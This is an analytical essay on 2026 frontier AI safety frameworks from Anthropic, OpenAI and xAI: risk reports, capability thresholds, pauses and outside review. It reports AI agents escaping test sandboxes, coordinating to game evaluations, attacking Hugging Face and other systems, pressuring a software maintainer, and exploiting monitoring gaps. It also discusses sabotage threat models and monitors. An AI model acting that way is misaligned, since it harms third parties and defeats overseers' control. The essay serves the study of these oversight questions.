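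Amodei's list shows that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety. It does not address the complaint about commitments, since a company that makes each of those choices once can decline to make it again. The argument from ambiguity is also weaker than it looks, because in May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards even though it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. The collective action argument is stronger, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will stop first.

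### How a Risk Report reaches a verdict

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. For each of four threats, staff describe how the harm could happen, what the models can do and which safeguards are in place, and then judge the remaining risk. The table condenses the summary of the first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026).

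| Threat | Evidence about the models | Safeguards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model inside an organisation | Anthropic's staff rely on the models heavily, but found no consistent dangerous goals | Monitoring, security controls, tests of the model's goals | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Good at long programming tasks, far from replacing researchers | Continued testing of abilities and goals | Very low |
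| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | High levels of knowledge | The ASL-3 protections | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Not yet able to help well-resourced teams | Continued testing | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The verdicts depend on different kinds of evidence. For known weapons, Anthropic accepts that the model is knowledgeable and relies on safeguards. For automated research and new weapons, it relies almost entirely on evidence that the model isn't capable enough to do the harm, so those verdicts can change with the next model.

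The sabotage chapter has the most elaborate argument. Anthropic first makes four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time:

1. Experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. Tests of the model's behaviour found none.
3. The model is not capable enough to have deceived those tests.
4. It can do little complicated reasoning that its written reasoning does not show.

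Staff then examine eight ways sabotage could happen, such as hiding flaws in code or poisoning a later model's training data, and ask whether monitoring and security would stop each one. The third claim matters most because, if it is false, the test results supporting the second are worthless.

The numbers in this argument are test results and usage figures, which staff combine using judgement. Anthropic says the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February verdicts are grades. The report uses expected-harm arithmetic once, to explain why sabotage is a priority. If sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50 per cent, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. Anthropic does not calculate an expected harm for Claude.

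The report also gives both the marginal and the absolute version of each risk. The marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the danger from other companies' models, and the absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer behaved like Anthropic. Looking only at marginal risk would give companies an easy excuse, because if five of them release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would make little difference. When this kind of argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval not only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer but also from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

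The second report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period to 15 July, showed how much a verdict depends on safeguards working as described. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months Anthropic had not applied its biological weapons classifiers to exchanges with contractors, about 400,000 a day. Anthropic had not noticed this when it wrote the February report, whose argument relied on those classifiers, and in August it downgraded that report's verdict on known weapons. The gap was less dangerous than the same failure would have been among the public, because contractors are a small and identifiable group. But the February verdict stood for almost six months before Anthropic disclosed the mistake, which it had found itself.

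Anthropic can also change a verdict by redefining the threshold. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" a team build one capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, the model must be able to replace expertise that only a few hundred specialists have, for a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires less harm but much more help from the model. A model that made a competent team considerably more effective without replacing its missing expert might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

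### What outside reviewers can see and say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets rules for outside review. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. They assess its reasoning, say where they disagree and judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They may publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct, except confidential information. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

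A review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The Trust can also ask for one. When Anthropic published its first two Risk Reports, it had not declared that any model had crossed that threshold, so neither report automatically required a review.

Anthropic nonetheless began a trial in 2025, when it wrote a pilot report on sabotage and gave the non-profit METR the redacted passages (Anthropic, 2025). METR later reviewed parts of both 2026 Risk Reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" verdict on automated research. The chapter on that risk was five pages long, compared with 45 for sabotage. In November METR agreed that the risk from the models covered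 by the August report had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the research threshold.

METR published the first of these reviews in May, more than ten weeks after the report it covered, and the second in November, almost twelve weeks after its report. For compulsory reviews, Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, but reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. A bank's model validators, by contrast, are supposed to finish before the bank uses the model.

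Readers also have to take much of the evidence on trust. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for a separate investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from competitors, but the redactions also mean that only METR and Anthropic can tell whether the conclusions follow from the data.

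### Two years of AI progress in one

The research threshold concerns AI that speeds up its own development beyond what people can check. Under versions 2.1 and 2.2, a model crossed the lower threshold if it could automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic then had to identify the main dangers from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, and it still published a sabotage report on the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. Anthropic still analyses sabotage, which every Risk Report now covers, but it doesn't have to declare that a research threshold has been crossed until its models are much more capable.

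Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the new threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. The difference is large, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers may have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and the easiest discoveries come first.

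Version 3.4 has the most precise definition. Anthropic meets the threshold in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration, which has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at double the previous rate.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
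- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration is likely.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold, which combine to a 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is an 81-fold improvement in one year, not 18-fold.

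Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic also would not consider the threshold crossed if AI helps a great deal but progress does not visibly accelerate. Suppose an index of AI abilities has been rising by 10 points a year. Other sources of progress then decline, so the index would rise by only 5 points a year without AI's help, but with it still rises by 10. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the measured trend is unchanged. Anthropic's reason is that the same balance could continue without any runaway acceleration.

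Defining the threshold as a break in the measured trend of test scores makes it easier to check than a comparison with a world without AI assistants, which no one can observe. However, it takes several new models to distinguish a lasting break from one unusually good release, and by then the acceleration is well under way. The definition reduces this delay by including a doubling that Anthropic expects, but forming that expectation again requires judgement.

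### Measuring the speed-up

Anthropic has three kinds of evidence on how much AI speeds up its research, and they give very different impressions. One is its R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the index doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with the remaining work, so the actual speed-up could be much higher.

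The second kind is what employees report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites METR's finding that staff using the most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive. The finding comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. If the staff were right, it would show how far productivity and progress can diverge.

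The third and most relevant kind is the trend in test scores. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

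The result depends on the baseline. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9. If the baseline is instead the fastest earlier period, at say 12 points a year, the ratio is about 1.6. The result also depends on seeing models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue that the index jumped once, with no lasting change in pace.

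Anthropic's estimates rose through the autumn. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI made research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. In September the company still found no sustained doubling, and it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for its model Claude Opus 5.5. METR published its estimate of 1.9 on 5 November. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 does not show whether the true figure is above or below 2, so a rule that required statistical certainty would not have been triggered.

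On 2 November, in documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November it stated that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

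Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast was the cautious choice, but it restricted Anthropic less than it would have a year earlier. Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration triggered required safeguards, and Anthropic could not train or release models without them. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports, with an outside review if important parts are redacted, and carry out plans such as logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. It has to delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have contained their risks.

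### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Anthropic's pauses in 2026 followed security incidents and public pressure, and no capability threshold triggered them. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The first break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour by the model Mythos 5. A letter from US Representative Casar's office describes the most serious incident, in which an agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

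Anthropic first told Congress that the July incidents were best understood as the result of badly configured tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that explanation. At the end of August it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error in simulated tasks. Rep. Casar's office then asked whether the company would also hold back training runs until METR finished investigating, as OpenAI had done with its largest run while it checked its safeguards.

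In August Anthropic raised its rating of sabotage risk from "very low" to "low", and SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the incidents. It is hard to say whether the February rating of "very low but not negligible" had been wrong. A bank can backtest its VaR, but Anthropic's rating does not imply any particular number of incidents, so no number of them can refute it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced further voluntary steps. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* lists the main ones. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to help develop later models. It also postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safeguards, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei stressed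 that no incident had prompted the postponement.

A six-week delay is a real setback for a company in a close race, but no earlier rule required it, so it is weaker evidence of a binding measure than the ASL-3 safeguards of 2025. The 14-day wait is a rule that outsiders can hold Anthropic to in future, but its effect is probably modest. Anthropic finished three powerful internal models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks, so the wait would take up about a third of the time between models. Researchers could also keep using the previous model during the wait.

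## OpenAI: risk levels as conditions for training and release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, grades models by their dangerous abilities. It requires safeguards before OpenAI can release a model or, at the highest grade, continue developing it. OpenAI kept these graded thresholds when Anthropic gave up most of its fixed rules. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model the highest grade for the first time, for its cyber abilities, and released it two days later with its most dangerous uses restricted. The company also paused training of its most capable models twice that year, both times after AI agents had got out of the environments meant to contain them.

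### The 2023 and 2025 versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described how the company would track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. Each model got a grade of low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories. According to TechFinitive's *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman*, OpenAI would release only models graded medium or below, and would not develop models graded critical. It could therefore develop a model graded high but not release it.

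OpenAI based release decisions on a model's grade with safeguards in place. Staff tested the model's abilities, added safeguards and ran the tests again. If the grade fell from high to medium because the model now refused the testers' requests, OpenAI could release it. But a refusal in a standard test is weak evidence that a determined user can't get round the safeguard. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI called this approach flawed. The grade now describes only what the model can do, and a separate report assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

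| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cyber; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyber; chemical and biological weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Grades | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Release | Medium or below, with safeguards in place | At High or Critical, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
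| Further development | No development at critical | At Critical, the same standard applies during development |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to bring a model's risk score down from Critical to Medium before releasing it. The 2025 version lets OpenAI release a model still rated Critical if the company considers the safeguards strong enough.

OpenAI now tracks a category only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet these criteria, and the company moved it to its general rules on political manipulation. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning unconvincing and pointed to the old critical level for persuasion, which covered a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their interests. Such a model could clearly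 do severe harm, but the harm might build up slowly, and reviewing releases one at a time is poorly suited to detecting gradual harm.

### What High and Critical require

The thresholds and the safeguards differ between the three categories. The table simplifies OpenAI's definitions.

| Category | High | Safeguards at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training make a known threat | Security controls; protection against misuse before outside release | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
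| Cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | As above, plus protection against the model's own misaligned actions in large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

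For self-improvement, OpenAI also defines the Critical level by speed. A model reaches it if, for several months, it lets the company produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI's example is making an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. Anthropic's research threshold is a doubling of speed, so a company moving three times as fast as before could have crossed it and still be well short of OpenAI's speed criterion.

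At the Critical level in any of the three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

To assign a grade, staff first run automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff test a version that rarely refuses, at its most powerful settings, and treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since users may find better ways to draw them out. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The group also uses "holistic judgment", so the grade is an expert opinion informed by the scores, and a score above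 the preset level does not decide it.

The standard for safeguards is even looser. Staff list the ways a severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each and the evidence that they work, and the group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI does not attach a probability to that phrase, so safeguards could pass whether they stopped 90 or 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch thought the 2025 version clearly better organised than the old one but "not much of a commitment" in substance, because it mostly left open how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

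### Who can overrule the company's leaders

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept the residual risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without waiting for its recommendation. According to the framework, the group has no ability to "filibuster".

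The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. According to OpenAI (2025), the company announced the committee in May 2024 to oversee major releases. The board could already reverse decisions in 2023. The first framework also had the advisory group send every report to the leadership and the board at the same time, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 text gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for more, so directors are more responsible for knowing when to ask. OpenAI's three announcements about its cyber decisions in August and September 2026 do not mention the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether it questioned any of those decisions.

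It is also unclear whether OpenAI still has a dedicated team for this testing. In 2023 it gave the work to a Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

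- Lowering the safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to prove this.

The argument for the clause is that criminals can choose which model to use. Suppose 100 of them a year want help with cyber attacks and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95. If a competitor then offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, those 95 can use that one instead. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent little harm while still hindering legitimate users, including people trying to find and repair the flaws that attackers exploit.

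This works only if the competitor's model is as good, as cheap and as easy to get. The competitor might also withdraw its model a month later, after OpenAI has relaxed its own rules. If several companies adopt such a clause, each can lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful company. OpenAI's third condition slows this decline but doesn't prevent it.

The argument also fails for accidents caused by misaligned models, because each company's model adds its own risk. If OpenAI's model and a competitor's each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 2 per cent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and its own chance rises to 3 per cent, the total rises to about 4 per cent, and the competitor's carelessness does not offset the increase. The first condition would rule this out if applied honestly, but OpenAI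 itself judges whether it has met the condition. The clause also does not require the board's approval, whereas Anthropic's policy does for such decisions.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its 2026 announcements on cyber. But under the framework, the advisory group must also consider the risk from other companies' models in every decision about safeguards. A competitor's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary decision without the public notice that the clause requires.

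### The cyber decisions of 2026

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in that category. The system card, the safety document published with the model, describes this treatment as a precaution. Anthropic had also activated its biological safeguards as a precaution nine months earlier.

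On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. The company paused some work on the model and began to monitor every use of it as an agent, including in training. It rated its previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company changed "cannot rule out" to a firm verdict of Critical. It gave three main pieces of evidence:

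- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol and, along the way, found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- Experts had the model attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks.

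This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous, but it does not quite match the definition, so if OpenAI erred, it was on the side of caution. One version of the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, but the published results cover a browser and an operating system. The other requires new kinds of attack carried out from start to finish, and OpenAI did not explain which of its results met that requirement.

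OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first raising the possibility that it was Critical. The launch post describes a staged release, first to a limited group of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI withheld the most advanced cyber abilities from ordinary users. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people defending computer systems through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own security.

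The case for releasing Astra at all depended on two sets of tests. In the first, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. For the other 8.5 per cent, OpenAI relies on separate systems that screen requests and on cutting off users it considers dangerous. The second set checked whether the model would attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

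A result of zero is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The announcement does not give the number of tests. If there were 100 independent ones, a model that misbehaved about 3 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. OpenAI also designed the test around an incident it already knew about, so a model could pass and still behave badly in a situation nobody had thought to test.

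### The attack on Hugging Face

That incident took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which AI agents tried to develop attacks on software inside a closed environment. Some of the agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

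METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

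Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model above High. The incident therefore came from models for which the framework required protection against misaligned actions only for large-scale internal deployment. Correct ratings would not have prevented it, because the framework's strictest requirements for such models were conditions for release, and the damage happened earlier, during testing. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have stopped the attack.

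OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had not monitored all the work in which models used tools. It has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

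The 30-minute rule is more like a bank's trading limit than the grades are, because it applies continuously and the default is to stop. Its value depends on how well the detectors work, and OpenAI had not published their error rates when it announced the rule.

### Stops caused by a threshold and stops caused by an incident

OpenAI stopped or delayed several kinds of work between July and November 2026, for different reasons.

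| Period | What OpenAI stopped | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, until it had built a more restricted method | Hugging Face incident |
| Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules | Critical threshold |
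| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | New escape by a model in training |
| From September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of the model's behaviour |

Only the pause of 7 August clearly followed from a threshold, under a rule that was then sixteen months old. The pause was narrower than the instruction to halt development suggests, because OpenAI wrote new security rules within days and continued work that met them. Some Astra training and testing continued throughout, but a significant amount was still on hold on 18 August.

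The pauses after incidents were broader, but OpenAI decided when to start and end them, without a rule fixed in advance. This lets a company react to a danger that nobody foresaw. However, the company can also restart as soon as public pressure eases, and outsiders have no standard to cite if they object.

OpenAI's September pause shows that it can be hard to establish why a company stopped training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions, for instance by reposting public information from the SEC elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a different event on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get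 limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, which supports OpenAI's later explanation.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. They found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It reported that no route had been both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. It also cut off frontier training from the live internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a new emergency control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

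OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which extended well beyond the two best-known incidents.

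The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither cause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI gave up a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised. The framework, OpenAI's main risk measure, does not grade model behaviour, and it lists the tendency to undermine safeguards only as a subject for further research. The decision is good evidence that safety tests affect what OpenAI does, and a sign that the measure leaves out something important.

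### Safety cases before training

OpenAI promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. It does not appear to have published the revision by early December 2026, so it apparently graded and released a Critical model under the version it had expected to update first. The only new framework it published that year, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and leaves the Preparedness Framework in place for OpenAI's own decisions.

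OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, gives the most concrete indication of what the revision may contain. In it, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working procedures and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

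Under the 2025 framework, development continues unless evidence puts a model at or near Critical. Requiring a safety case would reverse the burden of proof, because staff would have to show that training is safe for it to continue. This requirement would have covered the models behind the Hugging Face attack, which the Critical threshold did not cover, but only if it applied to evaluations as well as training runs.

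The reversal matters only if someone can reject a weak argument. Anthropic's February Risk Report was also a structured argument, and its conclusion about known weapons relied on filters that were not running for contractors. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings unpredicted behaviour. OpenAI wrote in its November description of the process that its determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group.

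Outside assessors could make rejection more likely. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine alignment and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have six people there for four months to test four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

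### A proposed limit for the whole industry

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far any company's AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common rules. The proposal addresses the same problem as the competitor clause, but does so by trying to raise everyone's safeguards so that OpenAI has no reason to lower its own.

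To define the thresholds, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N pieces that actually follow, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

For two pieces with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and developers have long used the measure to track progress in training.

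Perplexity has serious problems as a shared limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text differently. If two models give the same passage the same overall probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 80, their perplexities are 4 and 5.7. Companies could agree to calculate perplexity per letter instead, but they would also need to agree on which text to use and keep that text out of their training data.

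OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity changed over time, but it calculated the figures with internal code and outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company close to the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by training them to reason better, with little change in their perplexity.

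## Test scores as limits: xAI's failure rates and METR's time horizon

Anthropic and OpenAI leave the final judgement on a model to their staff and leaders. In August 2025 xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok models, took the simpler approach of setting numerical limits on two test results. Within a week it reported a result above one of those limits for a model it released anyway. The version of its policy that took effect in June 2026 contains neither number.

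METR publishes a different kind of score, the time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. GPT-4's time horizon in 2023 was under four minutes. By mid-2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tests to measure well, and estimates for one of them ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

### Two numerical limits

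In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that covered only models not yet in development. xAI promised an update within three months but took six to publish it. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without the safety report that is standard in the industry, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, covers malicious use and loss of control, and has one limit for each:

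- For malicious use, a model had to answer "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries. These come from a set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- For loss of control, a model's dishonesty rate had to be "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

xAI called these its criteria for deployment, which makes them sound like an approval gate. But it also wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a test had identified, and it gave no reason for choosing either number.

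MASK has 1,000 questions. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), testers ask the model each question in a situation where lying is advantageous, and separately ask it what it believes. The model has lied if its beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the total number of questions, including those on which the model has no consistent belief. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 questions and contradicts them on 430. Its dishonesty rate is 43 per cent, although it lied on about 54 per cent of the questions on which it had consistent beliefs.

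AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The objection is sound, because a model can score badly by obeying an instruction to mislead someone, and a model with dangerous aims could score well by telling the truth about everything except those aims. A limit of one in two is also lenient for any test of honesty.

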